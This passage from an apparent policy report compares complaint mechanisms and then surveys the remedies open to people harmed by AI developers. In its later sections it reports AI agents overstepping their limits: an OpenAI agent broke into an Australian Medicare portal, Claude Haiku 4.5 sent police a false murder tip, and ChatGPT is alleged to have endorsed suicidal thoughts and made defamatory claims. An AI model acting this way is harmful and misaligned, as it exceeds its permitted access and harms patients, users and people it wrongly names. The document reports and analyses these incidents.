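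Lawmakers have already begun to turn the Seoul frameworks into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law also gives companies a reason to be vague, because describing precisely what they will do makes them easier to fine.

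The EU reduces that problem by prescribing more of the content. Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company must assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and giving assurance that the system works. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read had scored zero on internal audit, a common way to provide that assurance. A developer that signed the code can no longer leave assurance out of its framework, though it can still give the job to someone who never objects.

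## Which design features go together with real remedies?

The rules of complaint mechanisms are much easier to compare than their results. The table sets out the rules for ten kinds of mechanism. Durations are published averages where these exist, and otherwise come from individual cases.

| Mechanism | Can it compel the company to take part? | Can it obtain documents? | Who decides? | What follows refusal? | Typical duration | Who pays the remedy? | Who checks compliance? |
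| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Contact Point (NCP) | No | Only what the parties supply | The parties; some NCPs make findings | A critical statement and, in a few countries, loss of trade support | 29 months | The company, if it agrees | The NCP, often not at all |
| Development bank's complaints office | No | Yes, the bank's own files | The office makes findings; the bank decides what to do | The bank can withhold money | Often years; 14 at Mundra | The borrower or the bank, if it agrees | The office or, at the World Bank's Inspection Panel, the bank's managers |
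| Company channel | The company runs it | What the company releases | The company, or someone it appoints | The complaint ends there | Rarely public | The company | Usually nobody outside |
| Certification scheme, complaint against a member | Only while it stays a member | Depends on the scheme | The scheme | Suspension or expulsion | 17 to 25 months | The member, if it stays | The scheme |
| Clothing scheme, complaint against a member's supplier | Through the brands that buy from it | Through an investigation at the factory | The scheme | Possible loss of customers | 7 to 8 months | The factory, sometimes with brands | The scheme, sometimes by asking the worker |
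| Bangladesh Accord, original contract | Brands, yes; factories, through the brands | Yes, through inspections | Inspectors, or arbitrators in disputes with brands | Brands stop buying; courts enforce awards against brands | Not published | The factory, with help from brands for repairs | Independent inspectors |
| US–Mexico labour mechanism | No | Through Mexico's investigation | The two governments, or a panel | Loss of tariff benefits or market access | 6 to 15 months in four recent cases | The factory | The two governments |
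| US import ban | No | Importers supply proof to free their goods | Customs officials | The goods stay out | 14 months for Top Glove | The manufacturer, if it chooses | Customs officials |
| French due diligence law | Yes | Yes, by court order | A judge | Penalties for delay, or damages | 6 to 8 years in two leading cases | The company | A judge, if the case returns to court |
| German due diligence law | Yes | Yes | A federal authority | Orders and fines | Not published | The company, if anyone; fines go to the state | The authority, with few staff |

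What a company stands to lose seems to matter at least as much as whether the body handling the complaint can award compensation. French judges can order a company to pay, but six workers in one case waited almost six years for €8,000 each. US customs officials cannot award compensation, yet Top Glove repaid its workers more than $30 million while the officials were detaining its gloves. The two cases come from very different industries, so the comparison is only suggestive.

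### Studies of several mechanisms together

Harrison and Wielga's data on industry schemes allow a fairly clean test of this because they separate upheld complaints from rejected ones, which removes some of the differences in how many weak complaints each scheme receives. In the three clothing schemes, where the accused is a factory that sells to members, complainants got some reported remedy in 633 of 678 upheld cases. In the palm oil and forestry schemes, where the accused is itself a member, 17 upheld cases led to a reported remedy.

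That gap probably overstates the effect of buyers' power, since the palm oil and forestry cases were mostly about land. Two of the clothing schemes also kept complainants' names secret, so the evidence for 616 of the 633 remedies comes from the schemes' own records. But the gap is too large for these problems to explain fully. The UN's Principle 31 criteria, by contrast, do little to distinguish good schemes from bad ones. Three of the six schemes say they have revised their procedures to meet them: Fair Wear, which has one of the best records, and the palm oil roundtable and Bonsucro, which have two of the worst. After its reform, Bonsucro had funding to decide three complaints a year across the global sugar industry.

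Connor, Haines and colleagues (2025), in *Inflated Promises and Small Victories*, studied fewer disputes in much more depth. They examined ten disputes over mines, plantations and clothing factories in India and Indonesia, and the seven mechanisms that people had used or tried to use in them, including the CAO, the NCPs and the palm oil roundtable. Between 2011 and 2016 they held 587 interviews and focus groups with 1,100 people. They then used a method called process tracing, reconstructing each dispute step by step to see what had led to what.

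None of the ten disputes ended in an adequate remedy for the individuals, although complainants saw some positive result in five, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Beyond Effectiveness Criteria* (2016), an early report on the project. Connor and colleagues concluded that a mechanism's procedures mattered less than its authority and leverage over the parties. Mechanisms helped most when they added to pressure that communities and their allies were already putting on the company, and they never replaced binding regulation.

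In *Nonjudicial business regulation and community access to remedy*, Haines and Macdonald (2020) used the same fieldwork to identify three conditions for a mechanism to help at all. It needs a suitable strategy, the authority and capacity to carry it out, and complainants with enough support to press their case. Each has to be present to some degree, but a strong institution can partly make up for a weakly organised community, and vice versa. They distinguish a "top-down" route to a remedy, which relies mainly on the institution's authority, from a "bottom-up" route, which relies mainly on pressure from society.

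The largest study covers only development banks. Accountability Counsel's *Accountability in action or inaction?* (2025) examined 2,270 complaints made to 16 mechanisms up to 2022, and included 45 interviews about 25 of those complaints. The researchers searched public documents for commitments, meaning explicit promises by a bank or its client to put something right or prevent further harm. They left the European Investment Bank out of most of the analysis because its records were too limited. Of the 1,796 closed complaints to the other mechanisms, 14% had produced a commitment and just under 10% had produced one that was completed.

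Mediation and investigation led to different promises. Mediation produced 50 of the 69 promises of cash, while investigations produced 169 of the 176 promises to change a bank's procedures. Someone who wants money therefore seems better off negotiating with the company than asking for an investigation of the bank. (People who want money may also be more likely to choose mediation.)

### Consequences and fact-finding

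Several kinds of evidence suggest that real remedies go together with **a consequence the company fears**. One is the gap between the industry schemes. Another is Boudreau's randomised trial, which found that Bangladeshi factories complied better with a safety law when they risked losing their customers. But the Forest Stewardship Council's expulsions rarely helped complainants, which suggests that a severe penalty is not enough on its own.

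*Recommendations for Non-Governmental Human Rights Grievance Mechanisms* (Wielga, 2023) suggests ways to stop companies from escaping complaints. A scheme could charge a member for leaving while a complaint is open, and a development bank's client could remain liable after repaying its loan. Under the second rule, Tata Power's early repayment would not have ended the Mundra case.

Research in a neighbouring field offers some contrary evidence. GPSA's *Social Accountability and the Effectiveness of Sanctions* (2022) looked at 11 reviews of research on transparency and accountability, much of it about citizens holding governments to account, and found plenty of theory about sanctions but limited evidence that they were key. This doesn't show that sanctions have no effect, and a ministry cannot lose its customers as a factory can. The finding is still a good reason to doubt that just any penalty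 will be enough.

Another drawback of buyers' power is that the buyers may have caused the problem, for example by setting impossible delivery dates. A scheme that punishes only the factory leaves that cause in place. Fair Wear has a formal procedure for checking whether the brand was responsible, but Harrison and Wielga could not say how well it works.

**Independent fact-finding** matters because the company has a large advantage if each side has to prove its own case. A dismissed worker, for example, cannot inspect her employer's payroll. Wielga argues that the mechanism should send its own investigators and punish anyone who submits false evidence, such as a forged payslip or medical record. In one Fair Labor Association case, a consultant found that a Dominican factory had violated the rights of six workers who had tried to form a union, and the factory rehired them. The Bridge schools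 case is a counterexample, because investigators established what the IFC had known about the abuse but the survivors still got no compensation for it.

A complaint mechanism's findings can be useful in court. Wielga reports that investigators from these mechanisms have been key witnesses in trials about the same events, and that courts have treated a mechanism's findings as proven. This can help complainants a great deal, but it is of little use without working courts.

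### Help, deadlines and publicity

**Outside help for complainants** appears to raise the chance of a remedy. Accountability Counsel found that support from civil society groups made both commitments and their implementation significantly more likely. At Porgera, the eleven women with outside lawyers apparently received several times as much as the others. But the Mundra villagers received nothing, even though their lawyers won in the US Supreme Court.

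Outside help may also matter less when a mechanism's own staff do more of the work. At Fair Wear and the Bangladesh Accord, staff advertised the service, took the calls and investigated for workers who mostly complained alone. The palm oil roundtable left much more of this work to NGOs, which usually supported its complainants, but its record is far worse.

One argument for **deadlines** is that witnesses forget and documents disappear, so a quick investigation is often cheaper and more accurate. Delay can also make a remedy worthless, because a family that has left town to find work may not come back for the old job. The US–Mexico mechanism, which has a time limit for each stage, supports the case for deadlines even though it often misses them. NCPs are a counterexample, since they take about twice as long as the Guidelines suggest and face no consequences for being late.

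The industry schemes that closed cases fastest also reported the most remedies. However, they mostly handled simpler disputes, so this does not show that speed helped.

**Published findings** have a mixed record. ANZ paid after the Australian NCP criticised it, but the Dutch NCP's findings against Uber have not yet led to anything similar. The palm oil roundtable's transparency has not helped its complainants much either. The effect of publicity seems to depend on whether someone with influence over the company, such as a lender or a large customer, reads the finding and cares about it.

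Complainants may also need secrecy. Staff at Fair Wear and the Accord told Harrison and Wielga that workers cared a great deal about keeping their complaints confidential because they feared reprisals. A scheme can publish what happened and what the worker received without naming her, but outsiders then cannot ask her whether the account is true.

### Retaliation, follow-up and money

**Protection from retaliation** probably matters most to people who never complain, which makes it very hard to study. Fair Wear received few complaints from Eastern Europe despite the region's large clothing industry, and its staff suggested that workers there were reluctant to use the system. The best evidence for protection comes from Fair Wear's confidential complaints in other regions. But complainants may also win a remedy without being protected. Liberian villagers kept their land in the palm oil roundtable's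 only reported remedy, though they said that the company had laid off complainants who worked on its plantation and would not rehire them until it got the land.

Wielga proposes that a company that retaliates should lose the case at once and owe the complainant the best remedy available. He would also hold it responsible for encouraging or tolerating threats by its allies. That sounds right when a company sacks a worker for complaining, but the mechanism would first have to show who was behind an anonymous threat.

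There is good evidence that **follow-up** reveals broken promises, but less evidence that it gets companies to keep them. Public records showed that banks and their clients had fulfilled only 35 of the 69 promises of cash in Accountability Counsel's data. In half of the complaints that Accountability Counsel covered in interviews, people said that meaningful contact had stopped after the agreement or report.

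After a geothermal project displaced Maasai families at Olkaria in Kenya, the World Bank's managers checked their own work and reported that they had completed every action. The project had built five extra houses, but residents said that 14 families had needed resettlement. They also accused the Bank's client of paying people 40,000 shillings each to say that the plan had been carried out in full. An independent inspector would at least have had to check how many houses had been built.

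The evidence on whether follow-up monitoring helps is mixed. The parties resumed talks a few months after the UK NCP followed up with Bonsucro, but the CAO's repeated monitoring at Mundra documented the failure for years without ending it. Comparisons between mechanisms are also unreliable on this point, because an office that checks carefully will record more completed promises than one that never asks, even if both sets of complainants received the same remedies.

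**Money set aside in advance** has the least evidence behind it of the eight features. Wielga suggests bonds and similar guarantees, which would pay complainants even if the company left the scheme or refused to comply. None of the mechanisms in the table requires one. The closest is the premium that tomato buyers pay under the Fair Food Program. It reaches workers without anyone having to win a case, but it supplements wages and does not compensate for harm. The IFC's programme in Kenya has a budget for services but not for compensation, which shows that money alone is not enough. A fund also needs rules about who can claim from it, and someone other than the company to apply them.

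### Why the causes are uncertain

Strong mechanisms have often followed disasters. Brands signed the Accord weeks after Rana Plaza, when governments, unions and customers were also demanding safer factories, so some of the repairs would probably have happened without the contract. But a disaster doesn't guarantee a strong mechanism. The Narmada scandal led to the Inspection Panel, which cannot make anyone pay.

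The best results also come from industries in which suppliers depend on a few large buyers. A factory that sells most of its shirts to two brands would be vulnerable to pressure from them even without a complaint scheme. The same contract might achieve very little in an industry where the accused company has thousands of small customers and losing any one of them would do it little harm.

Lawyers and journalists choose their cases too. They look for good documents, sympathetic victims and a well-known company, all of which make a settlement more likely even without their help. This selection could explain much of the link between outside help and remedies, though some groups deliberately take hopeless cases that nobody else wants. Accountability Counsel found most of its interviewees through civil society organisations, so it heard little from communities that had complained alone. It also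 avoided interviews that might have retraumatised people, which probably left out some of the worst experiences.

Researchers can study only the mechanisms they can get access to. Most industry schemes publish nothing about their complaints, and there is no reason to think the six that Harrison and Wielga studied are typical. Connor and colleagues chose disputes for variety, but access and available information also affected the choice. Ten disputes can show how a mechanism can help or fail, but they are too few to separate the effects of eight features that often occur together.

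The number of remedies counted as successful can also depend on when they are counted. The Dominican factory looked like a success in 2014, when an outside organisation confirmed that it had carried out most of its plan. Less than a year later, workers filed a second complaint, saying that the factory was still hostile to the union and trying to push new members out. Partly for this reason, Harrison and Wielga found it "prohibitively difficult" to decide whether any single remedy had been effective.

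A complaints office that can afford advisers for only half of its complainants could produce better evidence by choosing who gets one by lottery and comparing the results a few years later. This would separate the effect of having an adviser from the strength of the cases that advisers normally pick. Boudreau's trial shows that large companies will sometimes accept random selection, but no complaints office appears to have tried it.

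### How strong is the evidence for each feature?

This ranking goes by the strength of the evidence. A feature near the bottom may be essential even though nobody has tested it properly.

1. **A consequence the company fears.** A randomised trial, the gap between industry schemes and the timing of individual payments all point the same way.
2. **Outside help for complainants.** The association appears across many bank complaints and within the Porgera case, but the choice of cases could explain part of it.
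3. **Independent fact-finding.** The more successful clothing schemes all investigate, but so do several mechanisms that rarely deliver a remedy.
4. **Follow-up.** Studies document many broken promises, and only a few cases in which checking led to action.
5. **Published findings.** A few companies settled after public criticism, and others did not.
6. **Deadlines.** Faster schemes do better, but they also handle easier complaints.
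7. **Protection from retaliation.** The reasoning is strong, but the people it matters to most are missing from the data.
8. **Money set aside in advance.** Hardly anyone has tried it.

Fact-finding and consequences appear to work only together. The CAO could investigate Mundra but could not impose consequences on anyone. A scheme that punished companies without investigating would be easy to fool and unfair to innocent companies. Follow-up also needs a penalty that is still available when the inspector finds a broken promise, and at Mundra that penalty was no longer available once the loan ended.

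Deadlines depend on having enough staff, since an office with three investigators and 300 complaints will miss its deadlines or meet them by rejecting complaints. Protection from retaliation does little good unless workers have heard of the mechanism. The Accord handed out booklets with its telephone number at factory meetings, but more than half of the complaints it received fell outside its scope. As a result, many of the workers it had persuaded to speak up got no decision.

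## Where can people harmed by an AI developer complain today?

No single office hears complaints about AI developers. Someone who thinks a developer has harmed her must choose among regulators and courts, each of which covers only certain people and certain wrongs. If she chooses the wrong one, it may be unable to deal with her complaint, just as the Accord could not deal with Bangladeshi workers' complaints about unpaid wages.

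| Route | Who can use it | Against whom | What it can yield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, general tool | Anyone | Companies behind AI systems that the AI Office supervises | An investigation, and possibly an order or a fine |
| EU AI Act, downstream channel | Businesses that build on another company's model | The model's developer | An investigation, and possibly an order or a fine |
| EU privacy complaint | A person whose data a company has used, or a nonprofit acting for her | That company | An order to correct, delete or stop, or a fine |
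| Canadian privacy complaint | Any individual | A company that uses personal data | Findings and promises of change |
| US private lawsuit | Injured people and their families | The developer, and sometimes its executives or partners | Damages, a court order, access to company records |
| US state lawsuit | State attorneys general | The developer | Penalties, changes in conduct, sometimes money for consumers |
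| EU product liability claim | People with an injury, damaged property or lost data | The maker of the software | Compensation |
| National Contact Point (NCP) | Anyone | A multinational with a link to an adhering country | Mediation or a public statement |

### The EU AI Act's two channels

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems (finished products such as a chatbot or a hiring tool) and for the general-purpose models they are built on. Complaints about the two go to different bodies.

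Under Article 85 of the EU's AI Act, anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the Act can complain. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says consumers, affected people and public interest groups can use the AI Office's online complaint tool. But the AI Office handles these complaints only when one company made both the system and the model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, or when the system is part of a very large platform or search engine, such as Instagram or Google Search. National authorities handle the rest, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

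A person who complains to the AI Office has to give her name, the country where the incident happened and a detailed description. According to the European Commission, she then gets a reference number, and the office tells her if the matter is outside its remit. The office may also pass her complaint to a national authority if she agrees. Article 85, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, requires authorities to take complaints into account when they supervise the market, but it does not entitle her to a decision.

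The general tool also excludes any breach of Articles 53 to 55, which set out model developers' duties. Every developer must document its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Complaints about these duties go through a channel that Article 89(2) reserves for downstream providers, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

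Suppose a developer learns that its model has given dangerous medical advice and fails to report the incident. A firm that built hospital software on the model can complain, but the patient who followed the advice cannot, because the general tool does not cover the duty to report incidents and the downstream channel is not open to patients. She could use the general tool only if she found a different breach in the system itself, such as manipulation that the Act prohibits. She can still write to the AI Office, but it has no obligation to treat her letter as a complaint.

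The software firm may prefer not to complain. PPC Land points out that it would have to complain under its own name about a supplier it depends on, that the developer can read the file to defend itself, and that the Commission keeps the file for ten years after the case closes. The AI Office accepts anonymous reports, but only from people with a professional connection to the developer.

Complainants cannot get compensation through either channel. For most infringements the AI Office can seek a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and a developer that ignores the Office risks daily penalties, but none of this money goes to complainants. A finding of infringement could still help them in court. The Commission had both channels in place by the end of July 2026, so it is too early to judge their results.

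EU lawmakers did not think the Act needed to provide compensation because, as they wrote in its preamble (*Recital 170*), existing law already gives effective remedies to people harmed by AI systems. For most people, that means privacy law or a lawsuit.

### Privacy complaints

Privacy law applies to AI developers because they train models on text about real people, and the models then generate statements about those people. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can complain free of charge to a national authority, which must investigate and tell her the outcome. The GDPR sets no deadline for a decision.

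In April 2024 noyb, a privacy nonprofit in Vienna, complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. The case log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the authority first tried to get the two sides to settle. OpenAI wrote to the complainant in June, but noyb considered the answer incomplete. In September the authority decided that the case was not solely its responsibility, because OpenAI's main European office is in Ireland. The complaint did not reach the Irish regulator's complaint-handling unit until January 2025.

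In late October 2026, noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed the complaint as pending after two years and five months, which is how long an average NCP complaint takes from start to finish.

The second case is more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence (Fortune, 2025). In March 2025 noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model. That complaint also went to Ireland, and noyb still listed it as pending in July 2026.

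Even if Holmen wins, he would get an order rather than money, because under the GDPR people normally have to sue for compensation. The order might also be hard to carry out, because a model does not store its statements about a person in a file that someone could erase. OpenAI can filter certain details about a person out of what ChatGPT displays, but this does not change the underlying model.

noyb's record against other companies is not much better. In June 2024 it filed eleven complaints about Meta's plan to train AI on its users' posts, and by late October 2026 it had lost six and was waiting for a decision on the other five. Eight complaints against Twitter, now called X, were all pending too. But Meta did pause its plan within days of the first complaints, at the Irish regulator's request, and it did not start training on Europeans' posts until May 2025. The regulator may have had its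 own doubts, so noyb cannot take all the credit for an 11-month delay.

The queue is also getting longer. Contacts to the Irish regulator rose by 45% in 2025, and in early 2026 they were 60% above their 2024 level, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints*. One of the regulator's officials attributed the surge across Europe largely to people using AI to write their complaints. AI has made it easier to complain without a lawyer, but the same few officials have to read the complaints. The law may also become less helpful. In October 2026 EU member states approved a change to the GDPR that noyb says would create "massive loopholes" for AI.

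Workers who help train AI can also use privacy law. In October 2026, noyb filed five complaints accusing Scale AI, a contractor that runs a platform for such work, of illegally monitoring workers in Europe, according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*.

### What OpenAI changed in Canada

Canada's federal privacy commissioner opened an investigation into ChatGPT in April 2023, the privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined it the next month, and the four published their findings on 6 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Canadian privacy authorities concluded joint investigation into OpenAI OpCo*.

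They found that OpenAI had broken federal and provincial law when it trained its early models. It had collected far too much personal information, including details of people's health and political views and information about children, without valid consent. It had also done too little to warn users that answers about people might be wrong, and had not given everyone an effective way to see, correct or delete their data.

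By then OpenAI had retired the models in question and begun masking names and phone numbers in its training data. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* lists what the company agreed to do next:

- publish more about the sources of its training data, at the same time as the findings
- within three months, warn people who use ChatGPT without an account that it may train on their chats, before they type anything
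- within six months, make it easier to understand exported personal data and to challenge mistakes in it
- within six months, test whether its models refuse to give the names and birth dates of public figures' children
- report to the regulators every three months until it has done all this

These commitments are precise, with dates and someone to check them, which most NCP recommendations lack. The federal commissioner called the complaint "conditionally resolved". British Columbia and Alberta did not, because their laws have stricter rules on consent and OpenAI's models still depend on data it scraped from the internet. Quebec also considered the consent issue unresolved.

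The people whose health details went into the early models received nothing. The federal commissioner cannot fine a company or award damages, although a complainant can take the findings to the Federal Court and ask for damages there. Canada's investigation, like the case that led La Poste to rewrite its vigilance plan, changed a company's policy without compensating anyone.

Courts can also overturn fines. Italy's privacy authority fined OpenAI €15 million for its conduct in ChatGPT's early days and ordered it to run a media campaign explaining how it trains its models. In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision, according to WSGR, the law firm that represented OpenAI.

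### What American courts have decided so far

Americans who want compensation mostly have to sue. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, reviewed court dockets for an app company and concluded that by 25 October 2026 no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. The only substantive ruling he found came in May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of a lawsuit against Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play characters. Megan Garcia had sued after her 14-year-old son, who had talked to one of the chatbots for months, died by suicide.

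The judge allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product, which matters because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was not careless. The judge was also not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The terms are confidential, and no jury decided whether the app was defective.

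Social media companies have long relied on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's developer has a weaker claim to this protection because its own software produces the words. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reported that courts had rejected this defence for chatbots. There have been few rulings, however, and higher courts could still rule differently.

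Most of the cases are now against OpenAI. In February 2026 a California court brought twelve of them together before one judge in San Francisco, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The families allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave users information about how to harm themselves. The judge will handle the shared disputes over evidence and law, so each family does not have to fight OpenAI over the same documents. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported four more private suits in San Francisco in October, and the lawyers expect them to join the group.

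One of the new claimants, Charbel Habib, lives in Lebanon. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his 15-year-old son, Mathias, died after conversations with ChatGPT that Habib says convinced the boy that someone of his character was bound to suffer. Habib can sue where OpenAI has its headquarters, as the Turkish workers did with Yves Rocher. The court may still decide that the case belongs in another country, but it should help Habib that OpenAI made its decisions about ChatGPT in San Francisco.

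The quickest result came in a case about preventing harm. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days a judge ordered that his account stay blocked and that OpenAI give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Her lawyer said that OpenAI had refused to act for months. OpenAI said it had suspended the account when it first learned of the situation, on 8 April, the day before she sued. The order gave her protection and evidence, which an NCP or a privacy regulator would have struggled to provide in a year.

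People harmed by someone else's use of ChatGPT raise a harder legal question than users do. The family of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI failed to halt the family's federal lawsuit in April 2026. In another case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

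Courts seldom hold one person responsible for another's crime, so this is a serious defence. It is strongest where the user revealed little of what he intended. It would be much weaker if the logs showed that the company's own systems had flagged him, but only a court can make the company hand over those logs.

### Lawsuits by US states

State attorneys general can sue without an injured person willing to go to court. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October with separate but coordinated suits. Bernard and Hendrix report that the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about its products' safety, especially to parents. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes a similar suit by Texas. Iowa's suit has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which makes it the closest of these cases to the incidents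 in Australia and Philadelphia.

These suits use the same kind of consumer protection law as the case against Nike over its statements about its factories. They can lead to large penalties and force changes to a product, but the attorney general decides what to ask for and whether to settle. A family has no say, and penalties generally go to the state.

This litigation also leaves out many people. American lawyers usually take injury cases in return for a share of the award, so they prefer cases involving death or severe injury. A rejected job applicant has a much smaller claim and may have to join thousands of others in a lawsuit. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that an applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against the company that made the screening software, as well as against employers. That reasoning might not extend to the developer of a general-purpose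 model that someone else built into such software.

### Europe's new product rules and the law it dropped

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive to help people sue when a company's carelessness with AI had harmed them. If a claimant proved that the company had broken a relevant duty, the directive would have let courts presume, in certain cases, that the breach caused the harm. The Paris court treated causation similarly in the Yves Rocher case. The directive would also have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

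A revised product liability directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers some of the same issues. EU governments must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove that the company was careless. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage.

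The directive could help a family like the Habibs if they lived in the EU, because it covers death and medically recognised psychological harm. It could also help a patient whose hospital used software containing a defective model, since the maker of a component can be liable along with the maker of the whole product. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can claim against its importer or its representative in the EU.

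But the directive does not cover discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss on their own. A rejected job applicant cannot use it, and neither can Holmen unless the false murder story made him ill. The abandoned proposal might have made their cases easier to prove, but without it they have to rely on national law or the GDPR. So the lawmakers' claim that people already have effective remedies is more convincing for physical injuries than for the harms that hiring software or a false answer is likely to cause.

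### When the company runs out of money

A claimant who overcomes all these obstacles still needs a defendant that can pay. Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). It filed under Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises how it handles its debts.

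Such a filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company. People with injury claims have to submit them to the bankruptcy process, where they are normally paid after the lawyers who run the case and any lenders who hold security over the company's assets. The injured people share whatever is left with the other ordinary creditors. If $10 million remained for claims worth $100 million, a family with a $2 million claim would get $200,000.

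In early December a buyer won the auction of Character.AI's platform with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The buyer in this kind of sale can usually take over the business free of earlier claims, so a family harmed in 2025 would have to seek compensation from the sale proceeds instead of from the new owner. The service is to continue, and the new owner could earn money from the chatbots without owing the family anything.

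The families who settled may have been fortunate in their timing and in having Google as a second defendant. Moen reports that the settled cases ended in October 2026, the same month Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Any family still waiting for money from the company at that point would have had to claim it alongside other creditors. Google could easily afford its share of a settlement, but a small developer may have no such partner, and its insurance may not cover what its chatbots say.

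Bankruptcy can also put evidence at risk. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026), and Character.AI has said that the buyer will not receive accounts or data of users under 18. That protects children's privacy, but parents who have not yet sued might need those conversations to prove what happened, so somebody has to preserve them.

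### Harm that nobody reports

In all these cases the complainant knew or suspected that AI was involved. Holmen read the false story himself, and the parents found the chats. But an AI agent can cause harm on a computer system that the person affected has never seen.

An OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". Most patients may therefore have had nothing to claim for, but neither they nor their government could check this for about three months.

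Australian law requires organisations to notify people if a data breach is likely to cause them serious harm. The requirement does little good if the organisation holding the records has not noticed the intrusion. A patient who did learn of a breach could complain to the privacy regulator in Australia or try to sue in California, as Habib has, but she would have to show what the agent had done with her records, and OpenAI has the agent's logs.

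In July an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Detecting the tip and reporting it to the police took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times. The tip had gone into the spam folder, so it probably did no harm. But if detectives believe a false tip that names a real person, that person could face questioning without ever learning that software wrote the tip.

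People who are never told they were harmed don't complain, however good the complaint mechanism is. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). This is more than most companies in older industries have disclosed about their failures. But although a list on a developer's website reaches journalists and regulators, a patient in Brisbane is unlikely to read it and wonder whether her file was in the database.

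The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, which include hiring software. The employer, not the developer, has to give a rejected job applicant this explanation. The EU has pushed back the Act's deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027, according to PPC Land.

Lawyers and unions have no official worldwide record of AI harms to search for similar cases. *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure* (Venturini and Meira, 2026) proposes a permanent international mechanism for documenting these harms with evidence from affected communities, built mainly by connecting and funding existing groups and UN bodies. The mechanism would not compensate anyone, but it might help a claimant show that others had suffered similar harm.

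The EU and some American states already require large developers to report serious incidents to public authorities. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most advanced models to report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. It does not require them to tell the person who was harmed.

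## Can complaints prevent AI harm before it happens?

A complaint normally comes from someone who has suffered harm, knows who caused it and can still act. The most serious AI risks might leave nobody in that position. If a model helped a terrorist group make a virus that killed millions of people, survivors could complain, but the developer could compensate them for only a small fraction of their losses, and a promise not to do it again would be worth very little.

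Complaint mechanisms are also slow. By the time Canada's privacy regulators published their findings on ChatGPT, OpenAI had already retired the models concerned. That delay is tolerable when a model gets someone's date of birth wrong, but not when it can help people attack a power grid. Because complaint mechanisms improve through repetition, a clothing scheme that mishandles its first complaint about a locked exit can do better with the tenth. A pandemic would do too much harm to allow for that kind of learning.

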